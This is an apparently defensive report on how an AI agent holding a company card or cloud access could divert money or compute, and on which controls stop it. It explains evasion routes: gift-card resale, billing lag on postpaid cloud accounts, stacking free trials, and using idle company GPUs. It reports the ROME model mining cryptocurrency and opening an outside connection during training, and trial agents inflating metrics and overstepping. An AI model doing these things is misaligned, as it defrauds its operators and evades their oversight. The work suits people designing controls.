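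In gift card scams, someone tricks the buyer into purchasing cards and reading out the numbers. The buyer loses money, often realizes it later and may report it. If an agent with delegated authority bought gift cards for its own ends, the agent would be both the buyer and the one diverting the money, and nobody would complain unless the company checked the purchases. A checkout warning that only scammers ask for payment in gift cards can help a deceived customer, but it wouldn't stop the agent.

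The FTC figures also measure what victims paid, not what scammers kept after selling the cards or the goods, so they can't be used to estimate *d*. They show that gift cards can carry far more money than one agent's budget. Demand is unlikely to limit resale either, since McKenzie describes a market with plenty of buyers and too few cards.

### Controls on gift cards and resale

The least disruptive control is to block merchant category codes for quasi-cash, such as money orders and cryptocurrency, as Ramp does for agents. Few companies want an agent to buy these things, so the block should rarely stop a legitimate purchase. But it doesn't catch gift cards sold by supermarkets or general marketplaces, because the code classifies the merchant rather than the item. A company can narrow this gap by allowing only vendors that don't sell gift cards, or by asking a vendor to disable gift card purchases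 on the company's account.

Retailers can limit how many gift cards they sell to one customer. If a store allows $500 a day, that slows a thief with many stolen card numbers, but an agent with a $1,000 monthly budget could still spend it all in two days. Over a month, the company's own cap is already tighter than the store's, and other stores would count the agent's purchases separately.

A retailer can also delay a gift card's activation for some hours after the sale. This gives the company a chance to cancel, but only if it learns about the purchase in time. With a 24-hour delay, the gift card could be active before the itemized card data arrives at clearing. If a vendor emails receipts straight to a reviewer at the time of sale, the company can learn about the purchase much sooner.

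Itemized receipts are probably the best way to spot gift card purchases, provided the vendor supplies them rather than the agent. They work less well for ordinary goods, because a laptop bought for resale looks the same on a receipt as one the company needed. Someone also has to check that an employee has the laptop. The company can make this easier by locking the delivery address in its vendor account so that the agent can't change it.

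Refunds need a similar check. When an agent returns a purchase, a refund to the original card gives the company its money back, but store credit leaves the agent with a balance that the card's limits no longer cover. The card issuer can't force every merchant to refund the card, so the company should check each vendor's terms and compare the returns in its vendor accounts with the credits on its card statement.

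Speed matters because freezing the agent's card doesn't affect gift cards it has already bought. According to McKenzie, depending on the US state, gift cards have very long expiry periods, can't expire or must be redeemable for cash. An agent could therefore use gift cards to keep money from a monthly budget that would otherwise lapse. The FTC's *Avoiding and Reporting Gift Card Scams* (2023) advises victims to keep the card and the store receipt and to ask the gift card company for their money back. A company whose agent bought the cards would need the same records, and the agent may be the only one that has them.

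### When an agent has no need for cash

All of these controls depend on a diverter wanting to turn purchases into something else. Offenberg points out that a shopper who already spends $100 at Target loses nothing by receiving a $50 Target gift card instead of cash, because the card frees $50 of the shopper's own money. Whitmore estimated that only 20% to 30% of food stamp recipients would spend less on food than their benefit if they received cash, and found that the others treated the stamps as cash. A restriction reduces a budget's value only if the holder wants less of the permitted goods than the budget can buy.

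A misaligned AI agent may seek computing time that its card can buy directly. At $4 an hour, $1,000 buys 250 hours. If the agent had to buy and resell other goods first, it would get only 200 hours after a 20% loss, or 125 after a 50% loss. It would have no reason to take that loss if its card already worked at a cloud provider. It could also pay directly for access to another company's AI model, or hire freelancers for work it can't do itself.

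The conversion loss still applies when an agent needs cash, such as to pay an accomplice or a seller that doesn't accept cards. The $1,000 might then be worth $500 to $800, before anyone who helps with the sale takes a share.

A designer should therefore assume no conversion loss for any card that can buy computing time, model access or human work. For cloud services bought on credit, even *V* = *S* may be too low an estimate. For a card that works only for office furniture, for example, a 20% loss is a cautious assumption, since used desks are harder to sell than gift cards. So blocking cloud services on the agent's card could also reduce what the agent obtains from the rest of its budget, without lowering the spending limit.

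## Why can cloud and API bills pass any card limit?

A card limit works because the issuer can decline a charge before the company receives what it ordered. Cloud providers and some sellers of API access use postpaid billing, so they add up the company's use and charge the card later, often at the end of the month. By then the company has used the service and owes the money, even if the issuer declines the charge.

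Suppose an agent has a card with a $1,000 monthly limit on file at a cloud provider, and it rents 100 machines at $4 an hour each for a day. When the provider tries to collect $9,600, the issuer declines the charge. The company still owes the $9,600, and the agent has had 2,400 hours of computing time, when $1,000 paid in advance would have bought only 250. The provider might forgive the debt, but that wouldn't undo whatever the agent did with the machines.

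A declined card eventually stops the service. According to Google's *Billing*, a guide to its Gemini API for AI models, Google suspends access when an account has an overdue balance or a declined payment. Google Cloud's *Introducing Spend Caps* mentions customers who enforced their own spending rules this way, through "destructive actions" such as removing the form of payment from an account. This prevents new debt, but the customer still owes any existing debt.

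How large a bill an agent can run up depends on whose account it uses. New accounts usually have low spending caps. Google caps Gemini API use at $250 a month in its first paid tier, and Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a $500 monthly cap for the Start tier. Established companies can have much higher caps, with $20,000 to $100,000 or more in Google's top tier and $200,000 in Anthropic's Scale tier. Anthropic's largest customers, on its Custom tier, have no monthly cap.

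If the company opens the cloud account itself to inspect what the agent runs, the agent's card limit doesn't apply to that account, so the account needs its own limit.

### Twelve hours at $400 an hour

Providers offer alerts, hard caps that stop further use, and quotas. Quotas limit use in units other than money, such as machines, requests or tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process). Alerts and hard caps depend on cost data, which arrive late.

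Amazon's AWS has an alert tool called Budgets, whose spending figures update up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Suppose the company sets an alert at $1,000 and the agent starts its 100 machines just after an update. The bill passes $1,000 after two and a half hours. If the next update comes 12 hours after the last one, the agent has run up $4,800 in charges before the alert can go out.

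The bill is higher if the agent starts a little less than two and a half hours before an update. That update shows just under $1,000 and triggers no alert, and the next one shows almost $5,800. If the alert is set at *A* dollars, the agent uses *r* dollars an hour, and updates come *D* hours apart, the bill can reach *A* + *rD* before an alert goes out. If the alert then arrives at 11 p.m. and nobody reads it until 8 a.m., the agent uses another $3,600.

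The figures behind the updates can also be old. AWS promises only to update the billing data used by Budgets at least once a day, and at $400 an hour, charges could reach $9,600 between updates. In *Charges exceed budget notifications by multiples*, a thread on an AWS forum, someone studying for an AWS certificate described setting a budget to avoid charges and getting the first alert when the bill was already several times the budget. The replies pointed to AWS's documentation, which warns that this can happen.

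Slow diversion can stay below the alert threshold. An agent that uses $10 an hour for its own purposes costs the company $7,200 over 30 days, but if the monthly budget is $10,000 and honest use is low, no alert fires. Private DevOps' *Budgets and anomaly detection before the bill surprises you* recommends daily budgets because a runaway process that begins on the fourth of the month could otherwise continue for three weeks before it reaches a monthly threshold. AWS also has a tool that looks for unusual spending, but it can take up to 24 hours to detect it.

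### Alerts, quotas and caps at the main providers

In 2025, few customers of these companies could set a dependable dollar cap on their own use. That changed during 2026.

| Control | Type | How late it acts | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets | Alert | Updates typically 8–12 hours apart | None |
| AWS project spend limit | Hard cap | No figure given | Limited release in September 2026 |
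| Google Cloud spend cap | Hard cap on one service in one project | Sooner than billing reports, but not instant | Launched in July 2026, open to all in November |
| Gemini API project cap | Hard cap | About 10 minutes | Introduced in March 2026 |
| OpenAI spend limit | Alert, or hard cap if the customer turns it on | "Not instantaneous" | Hard cap returned in July 2026 |
| Anthropic monthly limit | Hard cap | No figure given | None |
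| Anthropic rate limits | Quota | Within about a minute | None |

A company can't assume that a provider's spending cap will keep blocking requests, as OpenAI's project limits show. In 2024, the developer Willison, in *Managing your work in the API platform with Projects*, welcomed a new monthly limit for each project, beyond which OpenAI would reject requests. By 2025 the limit had become an alert. The forum thread *Project limits not being respected* describes how a customer with dozens of projects noticed the change, set a $1 limit on a test project and spent past it. The customer received a warning email, but the requests kept going through. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the limits were now notifications and that the documentation was wrong. The customer could also change the limit from accounts that, according to the settings page, lacked permission to do so.

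Leaked keys were the main worry at the time. The Hacker News user ea016, in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API*, pointed out that someone who stole a key from a customer in the highest tier could spend up to $200,000 a month. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the return of hard limits to July 22, 2026. They are optional, and a company that enters a dollar amount without turning on enforcement still gets only an alert.

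Google's caps are newer and narrower. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, a platform for building agents, and two services that run customers' code. Ordinary rented machines aren't included, so a cap wouldn't have stopped the 100 machines in the example. *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists other costs that the caps don't cover, including Google's service for running large groups of containers. Each cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. Requests already in progress run to completion, and the customer pays for them and for any other usage before the cap takes effect.

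A person can lift a Google cap that has been reached, and it then won't trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount. Moving a project to another billing account deletes its caps. An agent that manages its own project might do either during ordinary work, so the company should not give it permissions for billing or for moving projects.

Anthropic pauses use when an organization reaches its tier's cap, and customers can set lower limits for the whole organization or for each workspace, a subdivision of the account. Some kinds of use, including sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, may not count toward the default workspace's limit. They do count toward the organization's limit, so a company that runs agents should set that one too.

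AWS's new spend limit covers a whole project and stops all the project's resources when spending reaches the limit. AWS describes it as the most the customer will pay for the project each month, before tax. It is the strongest of these controls, but in early December 2026 only some customers had it. *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, a December 4 guide from the AWS consultancy Convective, still says AWS doesn't sell a cap.

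### Why providers have been reluctant

A hard cap can itself do damage. AWS calls reaching the limit "a disruptive experience" and designed the cap for experiments and learning, although customers may use it for live services that can tolerate a brief pause. If nobody acts within 90 days of the pause, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. An optional control shuts down the most expensive resources about four days before the project would reach its limit. AWS saves copies of a rented machine's disks before terminating the machine, but it deletes a custom AI model on reserved capacity, so the customer has to train the model again.

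Storage spending is hard to cap because a provider keeps incurring costs for as long as it keeps a customer's data. Google's caps leave stored data and other standing resources in place, so the charges for them continue and the bill can exceed the cap.

The cost data can also be wrong. In July 2026, a bug made some AWS customers' estimated bills jump from a few cents to billions of dollars, as Shanklin (2026) reports in *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike*. Amazon said the estimates didn't reflect real use. An automatic shutdown tied to those estimates could have taken a company's website offline needlessly. A worse Google billing bug in 2025 charged some developers more than $70,000 for services they had never used, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026).

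Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, wants providers to make hard caps the default, with a checkbox for customers who would rather risk a large bill. Businesses may object that they don't want their applications to start returning errors, but Willison expects most of them to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. This seems clearly right for an agent's own account, because a company whose agent stops overnight has usually lost only a night of the agent's work. Agents that run inside a live product are harder cases, because stopping them can lose sales, as it does when a shop's website stops.

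Cost data arrive late partly because more frequent updates cost more. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, lets customers cut the refresh time of their budgets to one hour, but its *Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) notes that this uses more computing power, which the customer pays for.

### Prepaid credit

A card limit does work if the company buys credit in advance, because the card issuer must approve each purchase. OpenAI uses prepaid billing for new API accounts, Anthropic for most organizations, and Google for new Gemini API users.

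An agent can spend more than the prepaid balance on its account. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* explains that automatic reloading is on by default, so OpenAI charges the card for more credit when the balance runs low. An agent with $200 of credit and a $1,000 card limit could therefore use $1,200 in a month. Customers can set a monthly maximum for automatic reloads or turn them off, and turning them off is the better default for an agent's account.

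Some delay remains even with a prepaid balance. OpenAI warns customers not to treat the balance as an instant cutoff. Both OpenAI and Google let it go negative while their systems catch up, then deduct the shortfall from the next purchase. Google subtracts most Gemini API costs within minutes, so the shortfall should be small unless the agent is spending very fast.

Google's prepaid credit covers only the Gemini API. If the same account also rents machines, Google bills for those afterward. A company might mistake a $100 prepaid balance for the agent's whole budget, even though the agent can still run up charges that are billed later.

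### Quotas

A provider can enforce a quota without waiting for cost data, because it counts machines or tokens directly. A quota of five machines at $4 an hour limits spending to $20 an hour. If cost data arrive 12 hours late, an agent can spend at most $240 in that time, compared with $4,800 if it ran 100 machines. But the quota limits only the rate of spending, not the total, so five machines running for 30 days would still cost $14,400.

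Quotas for AI models can be too high to be useful spending limits. In what appears to be its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute on its Claude Opus 5.5 model. If input costs $5 per million tokens and output $25, an agent could spend $20 a minute, or $1,200 an hour. The highest standard tier allows five times as much, so a spending cap that took effect ten minutes late could allow $1,000 in extra charges. Most models have separate quotas, so an agent could spend even faster by using several at once. Input that the model has recently processed and stored also doesn't count toward the quota, although Anthropic charges a reduced rate for it.

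A company can set tighter quotas in its own account. AWS added such limits to AgentCore, its service for running agents, in August 2026. They cover requests, tokens and the time that connections stay open. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a copy of an AWS article, explains that a limit on just one of these would miss heavy use of the others. An agent stuck repeating a failed request uses up requests, one that reasons at length uses up tokens, and a long research session may hold a connection open with little traffic.

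### Separate accounts

Giving agents their own cloud account makes the other controls easier to use, because the company can close the account without taking down its website and can set quotas that would be too low for its engineers. A separate account doesn't cap the debt or make the cost data arrive sooner.

A separate billing account for agents also protects the rest of the company. Google adds up Gemini API spending across all projects on a billing account and suspends them all when the total reaches the tier's cap. An agent with a project on the company's main billing account could reach that cap in a weekend and cut off everyone else until the next month. A new billing account for agents would also start in a lower tier, with a lower cap.

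Convective combines separate accounts with region locks, which limit where in the world an account can rent machines. Without the locks, an agent that reached its quota in one region could look for machines in another.

### Automatic shutdown

Companies can write software that watches spending and withdraws an agent's access at a set amount. Its speed and running cost depend on where it gets its data. *How to enforce per-user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide on AWS's forum, describes two designs for Bedrock, the AWS service that provides AI models. One reads billing data, costs about $3.50 a month to run and acts about an hour late. The other estimates the price of each request from its log, costs about $15.50 a month and acts in nearly real time. The faster design is worth the extra $12 a month for a company worried about a runaway agent.

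The software company Jamf also chose request logs. HKU SPACE's *Tokenomics at scale*, another copy of an AWS article, describes how Jamf's system multiplies each user's tokens by the published prices and checks the total every 15 minutes.

The table shows what these delays would cost if use continued at $400 an hour. It leaves out the time a person or program needs to stop the agent.

| Source of the limit | Delay | Cost of the delay |
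|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets alert | 12 hours | $4,800 |
| Shutdown based on AWS billing data | 1 hour | $400 |
| Jamf's check of request logs | 15 minutes | $100 |
| Gemini API project cap | 10 minutes | $67 |

A gateway, a program between the agent and the AI model, can remove most of the remaining delay by checking the budget before each request. Vercel, a web hosting company, sells one that stops requests when a team, project or key has spent its budget, according to *AI Gateway now supports team and project spend budgets* (Philemon, McKenney and Zheng, 2026). AWS announced its own on December 1, 2026, in a preview for selected customers. *AWS re:Invent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that administrators can set a dollar limit for each user, group or role, and that the gateway stops requests over the limit before they reach a model.

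This comes close to what a card issuer does at authorization, but a gateway can't know the full price of a request before the model has written its answer. If an agent sends 100 requests at once and each costs $2, the total could pass the limit by almost $200. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes an exact check for quantum computers, which rejects a task before it starts if it would cost more than the remaining budget.

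A gateway also counts only the requests that pass through it. The company should keep the provider's key inside the gateway, since an agent that holds the key can send requests to the provider directly. A gateway for AI models doesn't limit rented machines, so the company still needs a low quota for those and a shutdown program that the agent can't edit.

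## What resources can an agent obtain without spending its budget?

If a cloud provider gives new customers $300 of free computing, an agent can use all of it without a charge, so its spending limit has no effect and its card statement doesn't show the use. A spending limit also doesn't stop an agent from using computers that the company already owns or rents at a fixed price, because they cost the same whether they run the company's work or the agent's.

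The card may still help the agent open a trial account. Google Cloud asks trial customers for a payment card and checks it with a temporary hold of between $0 and $1. Stripe doesn't normally show companies zero-dollar checks, so if the hold is $0, the agent could use a company's card to open a trial without the company seeing a record of the check.

### What providers give away

AWS gives new customers $100 in credit when they sign up and up to $100 more for trying particular services. It suspends the free account after six months or when the credit runs out, whichever comes first. Most new customers don't have to enter a payment card. In *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions*, Markovic (2026) describes how an AWS employee signed in with a Google account and gave a block of setup text to a coding agent. The agent built a small web service and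 put it online within minutes.

Google Cloud's trial is larger, at $300 over 90 days, but customers can't use the credit to rent GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, or to pay for the Gemini API, which has its own free tier. Microsoft's Azure offers $200 for 30 days, according to *AWS Free Tier vs Google Cloud vs Azure* (Aleinikov, 2026).

Other free offers renew weekly or monthly. GitHub, where developers store and test code, includes 2,000 minutes of computing a month in its free plan. Linuxiac's *Oracle Quietly Cuts Free Tier Ampere A1 Resources in Half* puts Oracle's free allowance at 1,500 processor-hours a month, enough to keep two processors running continuously. Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, typically allows 30 GPU-hours a week, according to AIMultiple.

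The table converts these offers into hours on a machine with two processors. It converts the credits at GitHub's list price of $0.006 a minute, or $0.36 an hour. Plain cloud machines usually cost less, so the credits could last longer.

| Offer | What one account gets | Approximate computing time | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Up to $200 | 560 hours, once | New customers only; six months |
| Google Cloud | $300 | 830 hours, once | New customers only; card check; no GPUs; 90 days |
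| Azure | $200 | 560 hours, once | 30 days |
| Oracle | 1,500 processor-hours a month | 750 hours a month | Oracle can cut the allowance |
| GitHub | 2,000 minutes a month | 33 hours a month | Stops at the quota if there is no card on file |
| Kaggle | 30 GPU-hours a week | 130 GPU-hours a month | Phone check; 12-hour sessions |

Providers also give larger promotional grants to selected customers. According to AWS's *Got a great idea?*, AWS has given credits to more than 200,000 startups since 2013. Startups apply for these credits, which expire, and accounts on the free plan can't use them. An agent would struggle to get such a grant for itself, but it might work for a startup that already has one. The credits would then pay for any computing the agent diverted, and the startup's card wouldn't be charged until the credits ran out.

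### How the total grows with more accounts

An agent could get a one-time total of up to $700 in credit by opening one trial account each at AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. With a card that has a $1,000 monthly limit, it could spend more than that in a single month, and might also be able to pay for GPUs.

To get much more, the agent would need many accounts. Ten free GitHub accounts would provide about 330 hours a month, and 100 would provide about 3,300. At list prices, each account's allowance is worth $12 a month, so the agent would need about 83 accounts to match a $1,000 budget.

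Providers try to keep *N* at one. Google Cloud doesn't offer its trial to anyone who has had one before or has ever paid for the service. AWS (2025) allows each customer free credits on only one account and adds up free use across all accounts in an organization. An agent that follows these rules can't get more by opening extra accounts, but one that lies about who it is might.

Small machines without GPUs are also too slow to run a large model well, though they can store data or run the software that sends requests to an AI model. An agent that moved its software to a free machine would still need access to a model elsewhere.

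### A criminal group with 130,000 accounts

Criminals have collected large numbers of free accounts to mine cryptocurrency, which means running calculations in return for digital coins. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes one such campaign, which the security company Sysdig named PurpleUrchin. Sysdig found more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at the application host Heroku, and 900 at Buddy, a service that builds and tests software.

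In January 2023, Unit 42, the research team at another security company, Palo Alto Networks, published a much higher count. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reported more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 at Heroku. The researchers had more than 250 GB of the group's data and traced its activity back to 2019. At its peak, in November 2022, the group was creating three to five GitHub accounts a minute.

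Sysdig estimated that a free account cost GitHub $15 a month and the other providers $7 to $10. If each of the 130,000 accounts had used one full month's allowance, the total cost would have been roughly $0.9 million to $2 million. The true figure could be much lower if providers closed many accounts early, or higher if accounts stayed open for several months.

The group earned very little from each account. Sysdig calculated that the group would need several thousand accounts and about $103,000 of GitHub's computing to earn $137, or about $750 for every dollar earned. The $103,000 is what GitHub would have charged a paying customer, so its own cost was probably lower.

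Reselling gift cards causes the same kind of conversion loss, but this one is far larger, at more than 99%. An agent that wanted computing power rather than cash would avoid the loss, but it would have to divide its work among thousands of small machines.

The PurpleUrchin campaign showed that sign-up checks failed against ordinary automation four years ago, and today's agents are far better at filling in web forms. However, people ran the campaign, so it doesn't show that an AI agent could do the same.

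### How providers responded

By 2022, providers had begun using CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out bots, and asking free users for a credit card, but PurpleUrchin got past both checks. Unit 42 concluded that the group had used fake or stolen cards at some providers and left bills unpaid, one of the largest being $190. A card check works better against an agent that has no card, but a company removes that obstacle when it gives its agent a virtual card.

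Phone checks can be harder for an agent to pass, as long as it can't read messages sent to an employee's phone. Kaggle requires a phone check before a user can run GPUs. In an older post on NVIDIA's developer site, Kaggle said its efforts against cryptocurrency mining had allowed it to keep offering free GPUs to legitimate users.

Providers have also made each account less useful to abusers. Google Cloud bans cryptocurrency mining during its trial and doesn't let trial customers request higher quotas. AWS's older free-tier terms, which still cover some customers, allow it to charge miners standard rates and suspend their accounts. These mining rules matter less for an agent that runs ordinary software, since its use could look like any other customer's.

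Free computing sometimes comes through a third party. Clark (2023), in *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked*, described a campaign that mined cryptocurrency on Google's AI platform using access obtained through free online courses. Google paid for the computing, although the course provider admitted the students.

A provider can also reduce its free allowance. On June 15, 2026, Oracle cut its allowance from four processors to two. According to InfoQ's *Oracle Quietly Halves Free Tier Ampere A1 Compute Limits* (2026), Oracle made no announcement, and some users found out when their machines shut down. Oracle's reasons are unclear, so the cut isn't evidence of abuse.

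Providers have little reason to look for one agent's modest use. GitHub (2025) reported giving public projects 11.5 billion free minutes that year, worth about $184 million. An agent that used 100 hours a month would account for less than 0.001% of those minutes. A company that wants to know about such use by its own agent will probably have to find it itself.

### Computing the company has already paid for

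A company's own machines can be worth more to an agent than any free trial. Suppose a company rents eight GPU machines for a year, each worth $4 an hour, and its own work keeps them busy 70% of the time. In a 30-day month, the machines are idle for a combined 1,728 hours, worth about $6,900, or almost seven times what a $1,000 card would buy.

The company's bill doesn't change if the agent uses the idle hours. Someone might notice if the company's own jobs had to wait, but an agent that ran its work at night and stopped when other jobs arrived would cause few delays.

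Staff accounts and shared subscriptions create a similar gap. On GitHub, anyone who can change a project's code can run jobs, and the project's owner pays for them. Coding agents usually need permission to change code. A company on GitHub's largest plan gets 50,000 minutes of job time a month, and GitHub can send email alerts when use reaches 90% and 100%. If the company normally uses 40% of its minutes, an agent could use almost 25,000 more, or about 415 hours, without setting off an alert. At the list price for a two-processor Linux machine, that time would be worth about $150. Any use beyond the quota would go on the company's bill.

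### The model that mined cryptocurrency

An AI model has diverted its developer's computing power at least once. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from the Alibaba team that built the agent model ROME, describes the incident. It happened during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. ROME worked on its tasks in sandboxes, closed-off environments where a model can run code.

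Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from a team's training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a break-in or a mistake in its network settings, but the alerts returned at irregular times over several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code, and the team could see in the logs that the model had started the actions that caused the traffic. It had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access to the server. Neither action was in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks.

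The team's account of the incident doesn't give the number of GPU-hours or the value of any coins, so the size of the loss is unknown. It is also unclear why the model did this, though the company lost the computing time regardless. The team describes the behavior as a side effect of using tools during reinforcement learning, and the model may have been repeating something from its training data without any plan for the money.

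The firewall could detect the mining because miners have to exchange data with other computers. If the model had used the same GPUs for calculations that stayed on the server, the firewall might have had no unusual traffic to flag. Low or irregular GPU use wouldn't have been a clear warning either, because a training team expects some unevenness. *Let It Flow* explains that many GPUs sit underused during training while the slowest attempts finish.

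### Controls that work without a price

A company can start limiting free accounts by controlling the agent's logins. AWS's new sign-up accepts an existing Google, GitHub or Apple login, so an agent using an employee's browser might open an account with no further identity check. The agent should have its own login, which the company can block on other sites, and no access to phones that receive verification codes. The company can also search the agent's mailbox for welcome messages from cloud providers and ask its card issuer to report zero-dollar checks. Neither method would detect an account opened with an outside email address and no card.

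Network limits cover some of those cases. If an agent needs only a code repository and two vendors' websites, the company can block everything else, including other cloud providers. This is harder for an agent that researches products on the open web. A list of permitted addresses, like a merchant lock, may not stop the agent from using its own account at the company's cloud provider. The company should enforce these limits outside the agent's sandbox, in a system the agent can't change.

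Someone needs to compare the jobs that ran on machines the company already has with the tasks people assigned. A scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run on which machines, can require a task number for each job and record how long the job runs. That makes unexplained jobs easy to find, but an agent could still hide extra work inside an approved job. A reviewer can look for this by comparing the job's running time with that of similar jobs.

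The company can also give the agent a quota of machine-hours. If the scheduler allows 100 machine-hours a month on the eight GPU machines, the agent can divert at most $400 of computing instead of $6,900. Charging each hour to the agent's ordinary budget at $4 would show the cost alongside its card purchases. As with a card limit, the agent must not be able to change the quota or bypass the scheduler.

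## What have AI agents done when given money?

Since 2025, several organizations have let AI agents run shops, a café and online businesses with real money. These agents had to earn money as well as spend it, unlike a company's purchasing agent, but the trials are the best public evidence of what agents do with a budget under light supervision.

### Trials with real money

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, ran one of the earliest trials. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent, Claudius, that managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Andon's staff restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

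A second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), followed in December. By then Claudius ran on newer models and had better research tools and machines in three cities. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay, so a person checked each purchase. Andon Labs had also installed machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven, most likely including Anthropic's. Late that year, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claudius in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where it could place orders of up to $80, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

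In 2026, Andon gave an agent called Luna a store in San Francisco. Moneywise reports that Luna had a $100,000 budget and access to a credit card. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers a similar trial in Stockholm with an agent called Mona.

Two other sets of trials came closer to an ordinary agent budget. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that had to promote a phone app using a bank account and a virtual card. The same group then gave seven models $300 each (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, September 2026). For *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, Andon Labs started 15 online businesses on November 30, each with its own bank account and debit card.

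| Trial | Agent or model | Money | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Undisclosed | About a month | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | A person checked each purchase | Several months | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Newsroom machine | Claudius | $1,000, up to $80 an order | Late 2025 | Gave away its stock |
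| San Francisco store | Luna | $100,000 and a credit card | From spring 2026 | Losing money in September |
| Phone app | GPT-5.6 Sol | $250 in a bank account, $100 on a virtual card | 24 hours | Spent $99.50, no new revenue |
| Seven businesses | Seven models | $300 each | 72 hours | Spent about $360, no revenue from customers |
| MMM-Bench | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | $1,000 for each of 15 businesses | 77 hours | Lost $2,742 in total |

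Some of these agents had less freedom than their budgets suggest. Moneywise reports that Andon's staff still approve Luna's significant purchases, so Luna can't spend the whole $100,000 without review. Lukas Petersson, Andon's co-founder, had nonetheless told Fortune (2026) that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker.

The budgets also barely restricted the agents in the shorter trials. Losses and revenue together imply that the 15 businesses in MMM-Bench spent about $3,600 of their $15,000. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, because it hardly tried to sell anything. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost $203 per business, mostly through heavy advertising.

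In Bottleneck's trial of seven models, the agents used about $2,800 of AI processing, which their budgets didn't cover. This was almost eight times what they spent from their bank accounts, so a company that monitored only the accounts would have missed most of the cost.

### Mistakes

Many of the losses came from poor judgment. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soda that cost $15 online. Luna bought too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). According to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A category lock would probably have allowed all of these orders, since a café agent needs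 to buy food.

In a mistake that looked much more like theft, Claudius for a time told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. Anthropic treats this as a hallucination, meaning the model stated something false as though it were fact. A reviewer who saw only the messages could reasonably suspect diversion, and would have to find out who owned the account to tell diversion from a hallucination.

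Procedures helped Claudius more than pressure to perform did. In the second phase, Anthropic made Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

### Customers who talked the agent out of money

Anthropic's employees soon found that Claudius would give discounts to almost anyone who asked. An employee pointed out that nearly all the customers worked at Anthropic, so a 25% staff discount made little sense. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also gave away items, including a tungsten cube.

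In the second phase, Anthropic added a supervising agent called the CEO. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the CEO approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which cost the shop more per sale than a discount would have. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, which supports the earlier warning against relying on a second AI agent as an approver.

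The newsroom trial went worse. Journalists persuaded Claudius to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A PlayStation 5 costs far more than the $80 order limit, so someone had presumably raised the limit or made an exception. Even a firm limit on orders wouldn't have protected goods the shop already owned. A company with a similar agent needs a separate limit on what the agent may give away, including refunds and credits.

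People also had to stop Claudius from making promises. It was ready to agree to buy onions months later at a fixed price until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. It offered another employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, which is below California's minimum wage. After a confused vote on a name for the CEO agent, it announced that an employee had become the actual CEO, and the project's overseers had to reverse the decision. A contract or job offer can leave a company owing money without any charge to a card, as can cloud services billed at the end of the month.

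Simulations show the same weakness. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, an artificial market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. Some models sent payments to sellers that had put malicious instructions in their messages. The models also tended to accept the first offer, even when a better one was coming.

### Breaking rules to make money

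The agents in Bottleneck's trials misbehaved while pursuing the goals Bottleneck had set, without anyone tricking them into it. Bottleneck told the agent with the phone app to grow the business as much as possible. After failing to place advertisements, the agent paid $99.50 for 50 testers to raise the number of users, and set up the campaign so that the testers had an incentive to buy the app. The number of users rose from 61 to 66.

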